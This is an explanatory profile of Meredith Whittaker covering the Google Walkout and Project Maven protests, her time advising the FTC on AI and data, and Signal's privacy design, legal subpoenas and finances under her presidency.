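# Meredith Whittaker after the Google Walkout: the FTC, Signal and her critique of the AI industry

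## The Google protests and Whittaker's resignation, 2018 to 2019

Meredith Whittaker is an American researcher on the social effects of artificial intelligence and the president of Signal, a nonprofit encrypted messaging app. She worked at Google from 2006 to 2019. She became known outside the company in 2018 as an organizer of the Google Walkout, a protest on 1 November in which about 20,000 employees left their desks over Google's handling of sexual misconduct. In November 2021 she became an adviser to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. She moved to Signal in September 2022. Both admirers and critics tend to describe her later jobs as continuing a campaign she began at Google. Checking that claim requires knowing fairly exactly what she did and argued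 there.

Two terms recur in her criticism of the industry. The surveillance business model means making money by collecting data about users and using it to sell advertising or other services. Concentration means that a few companies control a market or the inputs it needs, which in AI are mainly computing power, data and distribution.

### Her position inside Google

Whittaker studied rhetoric and English literature at Berkeley and started at Google in a temporary technical support job. She later founded the company's Open Research group, which worked with universities and open-source programmers on privacy, security and measuring internet performance. In 2017 she and the researcher Kate Crawford founded the AI Now Institute at New York University to study the social effects of AI. It launched on 15 November, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*.

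Her two jobs conflicted, because Google paid her salary while AI Now criticized companies and government agencies for, among other things, using facial recognition in policing. In the institute's 2018 annual report, Whittaker, who was by then organizing at Google herself, and her colleagues called on technology companies to protect conscientious objectors, whistleblowers and employees who organize. The civil liberties group ACLU of Florida quoted the report during her later dispute with Google.

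### The letter against Project Maven

Google built image-recognition software for drone footage under Project Maven, a Pentagon program. It joined as a subcontractor in 2017, but most of its staff didn't know until early 2018, when an employee wrote about the project in an unsanctioned post on the internal social network. Kowitt (2019) interviewed 32 current and former employees about what followed for *Inside Google's Civil War*. Executives told worried staff that the work was defensive, but some employees thought the software could make drone strikes more lethal and that Maven would lead to more military contracts.

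Whittaker wrote a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It demanded that Google cancel Maven and adopt and enforce a public policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (Fortune, 2018). More than 3,100 employees had signed when The New York Times published the letter in early April. eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018) gave the same figure and added that dozens of senior engineers had signed. Nearly 5,000 people eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned. Organizers made sure that a question about Maven came up every week at the company's all-hands meeting, and a few employees went on "interview strikes", declining to help recruit new staff. Management held three town halls on the ethics of AI.

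In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to build weapons. This gave the signatories most of what their letter had asked for. But Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it, and the principles allowed other military work, which continued in areas such as cybersecurity.

Pichai played down the letter's role in the decision. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said at a conference later that year, adding that he had listened to the people who actually build AI. But listening to them and responding to the letter overlap a good deal, since several senior engineers had objected to Maven before most of the company knew about it, and senior engineers also signed the letter. Kowitt credits the protesters with a part in the outcome, which seems about right.

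In August, The Intercept revealed that Google was developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Whittaker also joined the opposition to that project, and by the end of the year Google had told everyone working on it that they would move to other work.

### The Walkout

A New York Times report in late October 2018 triggered the Walkout. It said Google had paid Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android phone software, a $90 million exit package despite a sexual misconduct accusation that the company found credible. Rubin said the story contained "numerous inaccuracies" about his employment. Claire Stapleton, who worked in marketing at YouTube, suggested doing something about it in a message to an internal mailing list where women discussed their experiences at Google, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists* (2019). Seven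 people became the core organizers: Stapleton, Whittaker, Tanuja Gupta, Celie O'Neil-Hart, Stephanie Parker, Erica Anderson and Amr Gaber. They put the protest together in under three days.

The walkout began in Tokyo at 11:10 a.m. and moved west through the time zones, across 50 cities. The figure of 20,000 participants comes from the organizers. Segarra (2018), in *More Than 20,000 Google Employees Participated in Walkout Over Sexual Harassment Policy*, put this at about a fifth of the workforce, but that share is rough because contractors also walked out and she divided by the employee count of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Pichai expressed support in advance, and the chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, walked out with her team. Some organizers resented this support and asked why Porat did not use her position to carry out their demands.

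There were five of these. The organizers set them out in a statement for the magazine The Cut, part of which survives in Portside's *We're the Organizers of the Google Walkout. Here Are Our Demands*. A year later the Los Angeles Times' *The Google walkout* (2019) compared each demand with Google's response:

| Demand | Position a year later |
|---|---|
| An end to forced arbitration in harassment and discrimination cases, and the right to bring a colleague to meetings with human resources | Arbitration became optional for full-time employees in all disputes. Google allowed companions, but each employee may act as one only twice a year. |
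| An end to inequality in pay and opportunity, with pay data by race, gender and ethnicity open to all staff and contractors | Google restated its diversity goals and promised diverse shortlists for senior posts, with exceptions. It gave no response on pay data. |
| A public report on sexual harassment, including exit packages for accused executives | Google agreed to an internal report on substantiated claims, trends and disciplinary action. |
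| A clear global process for reporting misconduct safely and anonymously, open to contractors | Google promised to review its reporting process and set up a specialist team. Firms that supply contract workers must run their own process. |
| A chief diversity officer who answers to the chief executive, and an employee representative on the board | The officer's role did not change. Google gave no response on the board seat. |

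Forced arbitration is a contract term that requires workers to take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Google gave it up for its own employees in two steps. On 8 November 2018, a week after the protest, Pichai made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault, in a memo reproduced in Quartz's *Read Google CEO Sundar Pichai's full memo outlining updated sexual-harassment policies*. Discrimination claims still had to go to arbitration, as Meyer (2019) pointed out in *Google Will No Longer Force Workers to Arbitrate in Discrimination Cases*. In February 2019 Google extended the change to all disputes, effective 21 March. For its own employees, this went further than the organizers' written demand. But it did not cover contractors employed by other firms, and employees could not reopen disputes they had already settled, according to KTVU's *Google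 to end forced arbitration for all worker disputes* (2019). Quartz reported that contractors made up nearly half the workforce.

Kowitt counts arbitration as the only demand that Google met, which is consistent with the table. On the demand concerning the diversity officer, Pichai wrote in his memo that the officer already advised the board through one of its committees. Google refused or did not address the demands for pay data, a public report and a board seat, which would have given employees more information or a share in decisions. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer and longtime activist at the company, quit soon afterwards and named the lack of a board seat as the biggest disappointment.

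Google maintained that the activists were a small and vocal group. Its annual staff survey, which leaked in February 2019, suggests that discontent was more widespread. Some 74% of respondents had confidence in Pichai and the management team, down 18 percentage points from a year earlier.

Writers often conflate the Walkout with the campaign against Project Maven. VentureBeat, for example, included Maven among the Walkout's causes. That is wrong as a description of the protest, since none of the five demands mentioned military contracts or AI, but it is closer to Whittaker's own view. Speaking in a New York park on the day, she told the crowd about thousands of instances of harassment and discrimination and, in the same sentence, about "a pattern of unethical and thoughtless decision-making" over the past year (Refinery29, 2018). She seems to have traced both the payout and the secret contracts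 to who got to make decisions at Google. The 20,000 people who walked out had not endorsed that view, and many of them may never have heard it.

### The ethics council and the retaliation dispute

In late March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on the ethics of AI. One of its eight members was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Whittaker publicly criticized the appointment. Fortune (2019) reported that on 1 April employees published an open letter calling for James's removal over what they described as her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views. They argued that Google's version of ethics "values proximity to power" over the wellbeing of the people concerned. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's copy, *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019), gives the number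 of Google employees who signed, 2,476, but not their names.

Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon, had already turned down his seat on the council on 30 March, and MIT Technology Review suggested that Google might have picked James and another member to appease its critics on the right. Google dissolved the council on 4 April. It added a notice to its original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), conceding that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment.

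On 22 April, Whittaker and Stapleton posted an internal letter, which ten colleagues also signed, accusing Google of retaliation. Kowitt (2019) obtained a copy for *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*. Whittaker wrote that after the council ended, Google told her that her role would change dramatically and that to stay she would have to give up her work on AI ethics, inside the company and at AI Now. She also said her manager had blocked a transfer. Stapleton wrote that two months after the Walkout, her managers told her they would demote her and take away half of her reports, and that they later told her to go on medical leave although she was not sick. She said Google investigated and reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer.

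A Google spokesperson denied all the allegations, saying "There has been no retaliation here" and that the company commonly reassigns and reorganizes staff as its business needs change.

Press coverage generally treated the two complaints as one story about the Walkout, but they differ. Stapleton's trouble began two months after the protest, and her demotion, later reversed, was an event that others could check. Whittaker's began five months after the Walkout and within days of the ethics council's collapse, so if Google was punishing her, her opposition to the council is the more likely reason. Her claim was also harder to verify in 2019, because it rested on conversations with managers and Google's general public reply did not address what she said about AI Now.

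On 26 April, Whittaker and Stapleton led a town hall on retaliation. Roughly 10,000 colleagues watched it live or afterwards, according to an internal post that Fortune (2019) saw. The organizers said that more than 300 people had sent in accounts of their own. Employees staged a sit-in on 1 May, and a couple of hundred people took part at the New York office.

### Resignation and the farewell note

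By the summer of 2019, Whittaker was speaking in public for AI Now while still employed by Google. On 26 June she appeared before a committee of the US House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (Whittaker, 2019), she introduced herself as the institute's co-founder and co-director. She resigned from Google three weeks later, in mid-July, though some biographical pages wrongly give the year as 2018. She never sat on the ethics council, although Becker's Hospital Review called her a former member in *Former member of Google's disbanded AI ethics team leaves the company*.

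Whittaker was the fourth of the seven organizers to leave Google. Stapleton had left in June, and Whittaker wrote in a Twitter post, reproduced by Packt Hub, that Google was "pushing her out" to stop a movement. O'Neil-Hart, who ran trust and transparency marketing at YouTube Ads, and Anderson, of Google's News Lab, had also left. Gupta, Parker and Gaber were still at the company in July 2019. Irene Knapp, a senior software engineer who also stayed, said that the remaining activists were busy teaching their organizing skills to newer people.

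Whittaker explained her resignation in a note to colleagues, which she published on 16 July under the title "Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye". She wrote that she had spent years offering Google evidence and ideas for reform, but had come to think that her place "at the table" served mainly to create "the appearance of an inclusive debate". She had concluded that she could not continue her work at Google.

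Whittaker's larger argument was about power. She said Google was using its AI and enormous computing resources to move into one field after another, including healthcare, fossil fuels, city government and transportation. ThePrint's *Google protest leader leaves, warns of company's unchecked power* quotes a passage in which she wrote that the company, in the ordinary pursuit of quarterly earnings, was gaining "significant and largely unchecked power", including power to speed up the extraction of fossil fuels and to spread surveillance technology. She wanted people to ask who benefits and who bears the risk, and warned that there was "a short window in which to act" before AI became part of the infrastructure and too hard to change.

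This is close to a complaint about concentration, though she did not use the language of competition law. Even a perfectly accurate system would worry her if one company owned it and nobody outside could say no. She made the same point after she left Google, in remarks reported in The Irish Times' *'Short window' to stop AI taking control of society, warns ex-Google employee*. She said she was frightened by AI's tendency to "centralise knowledge and power" among people who already had plenty of both, at the expense of everyone else, and not by superintelligent machines.

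Boing Boing quotes the four remedies Whittaker proposed to workers, which were to "unionize — in a way that works", to protect conscientious objectors and whistleblowers, to demand to know what they are working on and how others use it, and to "build solidarity with those beyond the company". AI Now had recommended the second the year before. The third draws on Maven and Dragonfly, where some employees had not known what their work was for.

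None of the four calls for a regulator or a rival product, though she later worked for the FTC and ran Signal. This was not necessarily a change of mind. She had told Kowitt that spring that she put her hopes in employees because she did not see "many other structures in place right now that are checking tech power." By that reasoning, workers were the check available in 2019, and a different check might also work if one emerged.

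## Adviser on AI at the Federal Trade Commission, 2021 to 2022

In June 2021 President Joe Biden made Lina Khan chair of the FTC, creating a possible new check on tech companies. Khan had become famous for a paper she wrote as a student. According to Capacity's *Google faces dual Washington challenge as activist joins FTC* (2021), she noted in it how hard it is under current law to prove an abuse of monopoly power when the service is free. Google's search engine and most other products that run on the surveillance business model are free. On 3 November 2021 Whittaker confirmed that she would join Khan as an adviser.

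### The post and its limits

On 19 November, the FTC formally announced Whittaker's appointment as Senior Advisor on Artificial Intelligence to the Chair. Her post was in the Office of Policy Planning, which helps the agency develop long-range policy on competition and consumer protection. Two colleagues came with her from AI Now. Amba Kak had directed the institute's global policy work and studied the regulation of biometric data, and Sarah Myers West researched labor and the political economy of the tech industry. They and Olivier Sylvain, a Fordham law professor who advised Khan on technology, joined what the FTC called an "informal AI Strategy Group", which worked with the agency's technologists.

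The FTC's announcement describes Whittaker as a researcher on the political economy of AI who had co-founded M-Lab, a network that measures internet performance, and advised the White House, the Federal Communications Commission and New York City. It does not mention the Walkout. Time's *Meredith Whittaker* later described her job as advising Khan on how concentrated corporate power relates to the harms of AI, which is close to the subject of her farewell note at Google.

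Whittaker had no formal power at the FTC. The agency's commissioners, five when every seat is filled, vote on whether to bring a case or start writing a rule, and lawyers in its bureaus investigate. Khan (2022), in *Questions for the Record*, told senators that the Commission as a body has the right to set general policy, and that outside experts and consultants "provide advice and opinions" under the supervision of FTC managers. Khan was describing consultants, but an adviser on the regular payroll has no vote either.

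Such an adviser can still matter. Khan said elsewhere that the outside experts' work included writing memos, briefing staff, summarizing technical research for the lawyers on a case and directly questioning engineers at the companies concerned. Little of that work becomes public, so it is hard to say what any one adviser achieved.

### What the FTC did on AI and data

During Whittaker's first six months at the FTC, it had two Democratic and two Republican commissioners, so Khan needed at least one Republican vote to pass any contested measure. Alvaro Bedoya, a Democrat and privacy scholar, took the fifth seat on 16 May 2022, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2022). Three FTC actions from this period are relevant to AI.

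The first was a settlement on 4 March 2022 with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, its weight-management app for children. The government alleged that the company had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms it had built with them. The last requirement matters because a company that pays a fine and deletes its data can still keep a model trained on the data, and the model may be the valuable part. Whittaker may well have approved of this remedy, but she did not bring it to the FTC, which had already imposed it in its case against the photo app Everalbum, announced in January 2021, before either she or Khan arrived.

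On 16 June the FTC sent Congress a report on using AI against online harms such as fraud, deepfakes and harassment. Congress had asked how AI could help, but the FTC mostly warned against relying on it, arguing that detection tools are often inaccurate and biased and that depending on them gives companies a reason to collect still more data. AI Now's researchers had made similar arguments for years. Fox News' *Biden admin agency quietly leaned on Soros and other billionaire-backed groups* found that the FTC had credited advisers from AI Now in a 2022 report to Congress, presumably this one. Fox News did not name the advisers, who could have been Kak and West, so this does not show that the FTC credited Whittaker.

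The broadest of the three came on 11 August, when the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to issue an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on commercial surveillance. Such a notice is not binding and is the first step in a procedure that usually takes years. In this one, the FTC asked the public 95 questions about how companies collect, analyze and profit from personal data, including through automated decisions. Khan told Senator Richard Blumenthal that the word "consumer" in the notice also covered workers, so the FTC could consider employers' use of tracking apps and cameras. The inclusion of workers does not necessarily reflect Whittaker's influence, despite her history, because labor was a priority across Khan's FTC, which also signed a cooperation agreement with the National Labor Relations Board in July and issued a policy statement on gig work in September. The notice also dealt with what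 employers may do with workers' data, whereas at Google Whittaker had wanted workers to have a say in what the company built.

### The press and the leaked reviews

News outlets gave the Walkout much more attention than the FTC had. The Verge's headline was *Googler who helped lead 2018 walkout is joining the FTC* (2021), and The Information called Whittaker a "former Google activist". Capacity wrote that she left Google after leading protests over Andy Rubin's exit package, omitting the eight months in between and the dispute over her work on AI ethics. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) focused more on the job and described the hires as a likely sign of more regulatory interest in technologies such as facial recognition.

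The most hostile account was *FTC Appointee Was Pushed Out of Google for Political Activism*, published by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site that had obtained internal Google performance reviews. According to the article, managers repeatedly told Whittaker to focus on her job, gave her several critical reviews in the first quarter of 2019 and then asked her to take a more limited role. One manager called her impact on AI bias inside Google "nonexistent" or even negative. When she listed AI Now as her major contribution, a manager replied, "This isn't her job at Google." Unnamed former colleagues said she had no formal training in AI and had published no peer-reviewed research. Whittaker did not respond to the site's requests for comment.

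The article dates the "walkouts" to 2019, though the Walkout took place in 2018, and describes them as opposition to Google's military work, which confuses the Walkout with the campaign against Project Maven. It also refers to "Google's AI Now Institute", but AI Now was at New York University. The manager's complaint makes sense only because the institute was not Google's.

These mistakes do not discredit the reviews themselves, which closely match parts of Whittaker's story. She had said that Google wanted to change her role and make her give up AI Now, and the reviews show that managers considered AI Now a distraction and did reduce her role. The headline, that Google pushed her out for activism, is closer to her allegation than to Google's position. When Google denied her allegation in 2019, it cited routine reassignments and did not mention poor performance.

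The reviews complicate the timing. If managers were already criticizing her in the first quarter, their dissatisfaction began before Google dissolved its ethics council in April, and her opposition to the council seems less likely to have been the original cause. The reviews don't show whether the managers were judging her work or her organizing. By then she had spent a year embarrassing the company, and a manager could sincerely have objected to both.

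Whittaker is not a machine-learning researcher, as her critics say, and that would be a serious objection if Khan had hired her to audit models. But a decade of running research and engineering teams inside Google is a reasonable qualification for advising on how AI companies make money and what they control. So is the list of governments that had already asked for her advice. The AI Now Institute's *Meredith Whittaker* adds the European Parliament to that list.

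Fox News raised a better objection two years later. Besides Whittaker, the FTC had given advisory roles to at least four people from AI Now, an institute whose website listed just four donors, among them George Soros's Open Society Foundations and the Ford Foundation. The donors matter less than the FTC's reliance on one small institute for so much of its advice on AI, because an agency that does this will mostly hear one view of what is wrong.

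### The audit of unpaid consultants

The terms on which Khan had recruited outside experts came into dispute on 1 August 2022, when the FTC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, issued *Audit of the FTC's Unpaid Consultant and Expert Program* (2022), which examined whether the agency was following federal rules on unpaid consultants. The practice began late in the Trump administration and Khan expanded it in 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts* (2022). The audit concluded that the program "lacks a comprehensive system of controls", as quoted in RealClearMarkets' *Beware of Unpaid Consultants In Federal Agencies* (2023), and that it exposed the agency to legal, security and reputational risks. The FTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) lists three remedies: a written scope of work listing prohibited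 activities, an individual agreement with each consultant, and standard procedures for recruitment.

Federal rules bar such consultants from making final decisions on policy. In a U.S. Senate (2022) letter dated 18 August, Mike Lee, Chuck Grassley and six other Republicans quoted the inspector general's opinion that the wording of several job justifications came close to "a 'policy' function reserved for federal employees only". One of the forms, the FTC's *Justification and Approval of Employment of Expert/Consultant* for Andrea Matwyshyn, a Penn State professor who joined the consumer protection bureau without pay, promised her "an integral role in the Commission's strategic direction".

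The senators also wrote that the Office of Policy Planning had "no fewer than 14 unpaid consultants or experts". Khan corrected this in the FTC's reply, writing that the office had 14 people in unpaid positions but only nine were consultants or experts. Three others were on loan from other federal agencies, one was a Presidential Management Fellow, and one was there under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets outsiders work temporarily in government while a non-federal employer keeps paying them (Grassley, 2023).

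Khan was right about the numbers, and she maintained that none of the nine had made policy. But she also confirmed that the FTC had never advertised the posts, and that it had amended each consultant's description of duties to say that they would not determine policy. Fox News dates the amendments for Kak and West to August 2022, the month of the audit. The new wording also added "supporting Bureau staff on cases and enforcement matters". The audit exposed sloppy paperwork and unclear limits, but it did not establish that consultants had made decisions that belonged to the commissioners.

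The evidence suggests that Whittaker was not one of the nine unpaid consultants, but does not settle it. Before her appointment, The Information reported, citing a person with knowledge of the plan, that the FTC was expected to hire her full time. Fox News described amended job forms for Kak and West, but for Whittaker it described only her appointment. The FTC's announcement called Whittaker an adviser "to the Chair", a phrase it did not use for Kak or West. Khan told the senators that two of the unpaid consultants had served as advisers to the chair, and she named the economist John Kwoka and Spencer Waller. If Whittaker had also been unpaid, Khan would probably have named her too.

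This evidence is not conclusive. Khan may have counted her among the "technologists", whom other managers supervised, and her contract may have differed from what was expected before she was hired. Khan's reply included names and job forms, and in January 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the main business lobby, published the records it had requested on unpaid experts. These documents may show whether she was an unpaid consultant. Critics should not list her as one until someone produces a record that confirms it.

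### Her departure and the fate of Khan's policies

Whittaker left the FTC for Signal in September 2022, after about ten months, while the comment period on the surveillance notice was still open. House Republicans took up the consultant dispute the following month.

In a mid-2023 interview, Whittaker said she had joined without illusions but learned on the job how fierce the opposition was. She praised the vision in Khan's office but said the machinery was hard to operate under such conditions. She blamed technology lobbyists, the Chamber of Commerce and some FTC staff who, she said, hoped to become a company's chief in-house lawyer and did not want their names on anything that looked anti-business. The Chamber's records request supports part of this account. Her remark about colleagues' motives is a guess about people she did not name, and the audit is hard to attribute to lobbying because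 it came from the agency's own watchdog.

Around the same time, she told the news site Context that meaningful regulation depended on the people most exposed to AI's harms "building power and making demands". In 2019 she had turned to workers because she saw few other checks on the industry. Ten months in government seem to have persuaded her that regulators need the same kind of pressure behind them.

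Most of Khan's record on data dates from after Whittaker's departure. In early 2023 the commissioners voted to set up a permanent Office of Technology, as its head, Stephanie Nguyen, recalled in a transcript from the FTC (2024). The office gave the agency its own staff for some of the work it had borrowed consultants to do. A study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies followed in 2024. *Khan, ex-FTC officials say they left ‘durable blueprint’ for digital privacy enforcement* (Swift, 2025) describes an "unprecedented burst" of data protection cases between 2022 and January 2025, many of them based on the FTC's power to police unfair practices.

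Khan, Nguyen and Samuel Levine, who had run consumer protection, set out the reasoning in a law review article. For decades the FTC had mainly asked whether a company told users what it was doing and kept its word. They wanted the agency to ask whether collecting the data was acceptable in the first place, and to target the business models behind it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the article passes over cases from the 2010s that had already extended the unfairness power in this direction. The IAPP also quotes the former officials' admission that the strategy's "institutional durability remains an open question".

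Only parts of it have lasted so far. The surveillance notice, the largest project of Whittaker's time at the agency, had not led to a proposed rule when Khan left in January 2025. Protection of children has held up best. Republican commissioners joined in adopting a stricter children's privacy rule that month, and it took effect in June. The new leadership changed course on AI. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order that Khan's commission had imposed on Rytr, an AI writing tool it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews. The FTC cited President Trump's plan to remove obstacles to AI development. At a hearing covered in Tech Policy Press' *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*, one senator accused Khan of going "well outside the agency's legal authority".

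By July 2026 the FTC was examining the "accuracy" of AI models, apparently focusing on language models. The digital rights group EFF (2026) and its allies objected that a single statement from a model can be accurate or inaccurate, but that the word has no clear meaning for the behavior of a whole model, just as it has none for a search engine's algorithm. The FTC's focus had changed greatly since its August 2022 notice, which was about how companies get their data and what they earn from it.

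## President of Signal, 2022 to 2026

Whittaker became president of Signal, a new post, on 12 September 2022. Her announcement, *A Message from Signal's New President* (2022), lists her duties as guiding strategy, keeping the organization financially sustainable and improving how it communicates with the public. She would work with Signal's existing chief executive.

She called the move "a happy step on a long continuum, not a dramatic change", referring to her history with Signal. She had supported the project since it was two apps called RedPhone and TextSecure, had traded ideas with its founder, Moxie Marlinspike, for nearly a decade, and had sat on the board since 2020. She was therefore helping to direct Signal before Lina Khan hired her, so her career doesn't fit a simple sequence of protest, then government, then a rival product. Her announcement never mentions the Walkout. It comes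 closest when she says she had been willing to "stand up to large institutions", and it ends with "Onward!", the first word of her farewell note at Google.

Press coverage of Whittaker's presidency emphasized her past at Google. Hinchliffe (2022), in *Signal president Meredith Whittaker is building an alternative*, introduced her in Fortune as a Walkout organizer and, like several earlier writers, presented the Pentagon contract as one of the Walkout's causes. TIME went further in 2023 and combined the Google protests, her work at the FTC and Signal into one story about AI. Whittaker encouraged this, telling the magazine that Signal worked inside the tech industry and against it, and was trying to make "something that interrupts the data pipelines" on which AI companies depend.

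That last claim gives Signal too much credit. The far larger WhatsApp also encrypts message contents, and AI companies have trained their models mostly on public text and images. TIME's own description of the app as a "small but symbolic" step is fairer.

### The argument against surveillance, and who controls Signal

Whittaker criticizes the surveillance business model mainly for its incentives. A company that earns money from data has a reason to collect more of it, and a service with many users attracts more users, so the early winners become monopolies. They then hold the data and computing power that AI requires. In her announcement, she called such AI a "surveillance derivative".

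Whittaker thinks a chief executive's good intentions don't help much. She told Hinchliffe that an enlightened chief executive might decide something felt wrong, "but then the board is going to fire them", because directors have a duty to shareholders. This complaint is more structural than the ones she made at Google, where she had spent years trying to persuade executives.

Signal's structure is meant to remove the incentive to sell user data. The app's maker is owned by the Signal Technology Foundation, a nonprofit formed in 2018 that has no shareholders to pay. In *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive* (2023), Whittaker and her colleague Lund argued that relying on many small donors would also keep Signal "accountable to the people who use Signal". Encryption is a further safeguard because it prevents Signal from reading the data it would need to sell.

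The Signal Foundation's accountability is limited because it has a single legal member, Brian Acton, who co-founded WhatsApp and later funded Signal. According to the foundation's 2024 tax filing, reproduced by the data site Siviq, Acton alone elects the directors and can remove them. He is also the foundation's president, secretary and treasurer, and chief executive of Signal. Whittaker's formal title is president of Signal Messenger, the operating company, although TIME and others call her president of the foundation. The other directors in 2024 were Katherine Maher, Jay Sullivan and Amba Kak, Whittaker's former colleague at AI Now and the FTC.

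Donors can stop giving and users can leave, but neither group has a vote. Nonprofit law would prevent Acton from paying himself Signal's profits, and nothing suggests that he has interfered with its privacy commitments. But users depend on his judgment to a degree that is in tension with Whittaker's distrust of enlightened executives.

### What Signal can see

End-to-end encryption means only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. The sender's phone scrambles the message before sending it, using a key that Signal's servers never have. The app switches to a new key for every message, so someone who steals one key cannot read earlier messages. A server holds the scrambled message in a queue and removes it once the recipient's phone has collected it.

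WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol for message contents. Signal differs more in how it treats metadata, the information about who is talking to whom:

- The app encrypts profile names, photos and group membership, which many services store in readable form.
- To find out which of a user's contacts are on Signal, the app sends the address book to a sealed part of a server's processor that Signal's own staff cannot look into.
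- A feature called sealed sender hides from the server who sent a message.
- Calls from strangers go through a relay, so the caller cannot learn the recipient's internet address.

Signal still knows which phone numbers have accounts, when each account was created and the date on which it last connected. Court orders show that it has little else. In a case that Signal (2026) published in March, a grand jury in Washington, DC, asked about 37 phone numbers. Seven had no account, Signal had nothing on another 24 for the period in question, and it supplied dates and times for the remaining six. The prosecutors had asked only about account creation and last connection, apparently because they knew that asking for more would be pointless.

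A second subpoena from the same court, issued on 5 October 2026, asked for "all customer or subscriber account information" on four numbers. Its standard instructions requested images of cheques and deposit slips, and Signal concluded that the instructions were written for banks. Three of the numbers had no account, according to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026). For the fourth, Signal gave the time the account was created and the date it last connected. WhatsApp, by comparison, could give police a user's name, email and IP addresses, profile photo and address book, according to a 2021 Daily Dot article.

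Signal's *Government Requests* page lists eight such cases since 2016. The total is probably higher, because a court can forbid Signal to reveal a request. The first of the two Washington subpoenas came with a one-year gag order, which the American Civil Liberties Union persuaded the court to relax. The authorities learn even from a short answer whether a given person's number is registered.

Users have had to trust that the software does what Signal says. Its public code helps, and in November 2026 they got much stronger evidence from Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Whittaker's former employer. DeepMind had used AI agents to prove that one-to-one chats in Signal's core library have the security properties Signal intends. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, and a computer program has checked every step. They apply to the compiled program and hold even if an attacker controls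 the network and Signal's servers. When the researchers put two previously repaired flaws back into a copy of the code, the system proved both versions insecure.

The proofs do not cover group chats, sealed sender, the server software or key generation. They also assume that both people already have each other's genuine identity keys, which in practice means they have checked whom they are talking to.

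### The money

"Privacy is Priceless" put Signal's infrastructure costs at about $14 million a year. The largest item was $6 million for sending codes to verify new users' phone numbers. Servers cost $2.9 million, bandwidth $2.8 million, temporary storage $1.3 million and other services $700,000. Staff cost another $19 million. Signal had about 50 full-time employees, compared with roughly 3,100 at the company behind LINE, a messaging app popular in Japan.

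Signal spends heavily on the codes it texts to verify phone numbers. It requires a number because otherwise spammers could open accounts without limit, but prosecutors also use the number to look people up. Telephone companies have raised their prices for these texts, and some network operators generate fake sign-ups with accomplices to collect the fees.

Protecting privacy can also be expensive. Signal's system for matching contacts once needed nearly 600 servers and cost more than $2 million a year. Whittaker and Lund wrote that better algorithms and hardware had cut this to about ten servers, even as traffic grew. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy Signal, because its engineers have already done some of the hard research.

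Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Signal Technology Foundation* and the 2024 filing show how Signal has funded its operations. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Donations | Other revenue | Expenses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 33.1 | −20.4 |
| 2022 | 23.4 | 2.6 | 30.5 | −4.4 |
| 2023 | 22.7 | 13.1 | 35.8 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 21.8 | 7.6 | 38.0 | −8.6 |

Donations to Signal more than doubled in 2022, but Whittaker arrived in September of that year and deserves little of the credit. Donations have fallen slightly every year since. In 2024 they made up 74% of revenue and covered 57% of expenses.

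Signal nearly broke even in 2023 because of $10.3 million reported on its tax form as program service revenue. In 2024, this category consisted of $6.4 million in licensing fees. The filings do not identify the customers. WhatsApp and Google are obvious candidates because both use Signal's protocol, but this is a guess. If it is right, Signal's alternative to the surveillance business model is partly funded by companies that use that model.

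The filing only partly shows whether the donations come from small donors. To keep their status as public charities, nonprofits must calculate how much each donor gave above 2% of the organization's total support over five years. For Signal this threshold was about $2 million, and the excess from all donors combined was only $467,000, so no single person or company can have given more than about $2.5 million directly between 2020 and 2024. The calculation excludes gifts that pass through another charity and does not distinguish a $5 donor from one who gives $500,000. Still, Signal does not appear to depend on one rich person's annual gifts.

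Signal depends on a loan from one rich person. At the end of 2024 it owed $33.8 million to its officers or directors, more than its total assets. The filing does not name the lender, but Whittaker and Lund acknowledge "a generous initial loan from Brian Acton". The debt grew by $876,064 that year, exactly the interest Signal recorded, so Acton does not seem to be covering current losses with new loans.

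Signal may owe Acton much more than its accounts show. Its liabilities fell from $105 million at the end of 2018 to $38 million a year later, while its assets fell by only $23 million, so it cannot simply have repaid the difference. More likely, its accountants began to record a very long, low-interest loan at its present value. Signal's future depends partly on whether Acton eventually demands the full amount or forgives it.

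Signal has enough money for now. It held $27.2 million in cash, savings and securities at the end of 2024, $3.8 million less than a year earlier. But Whittaker and Lund had forecast costs of about $50 million a year by 2025. If costs reached that level and revenue stayed at its 2024 level, Signal would use up those reserves in about 16 months.

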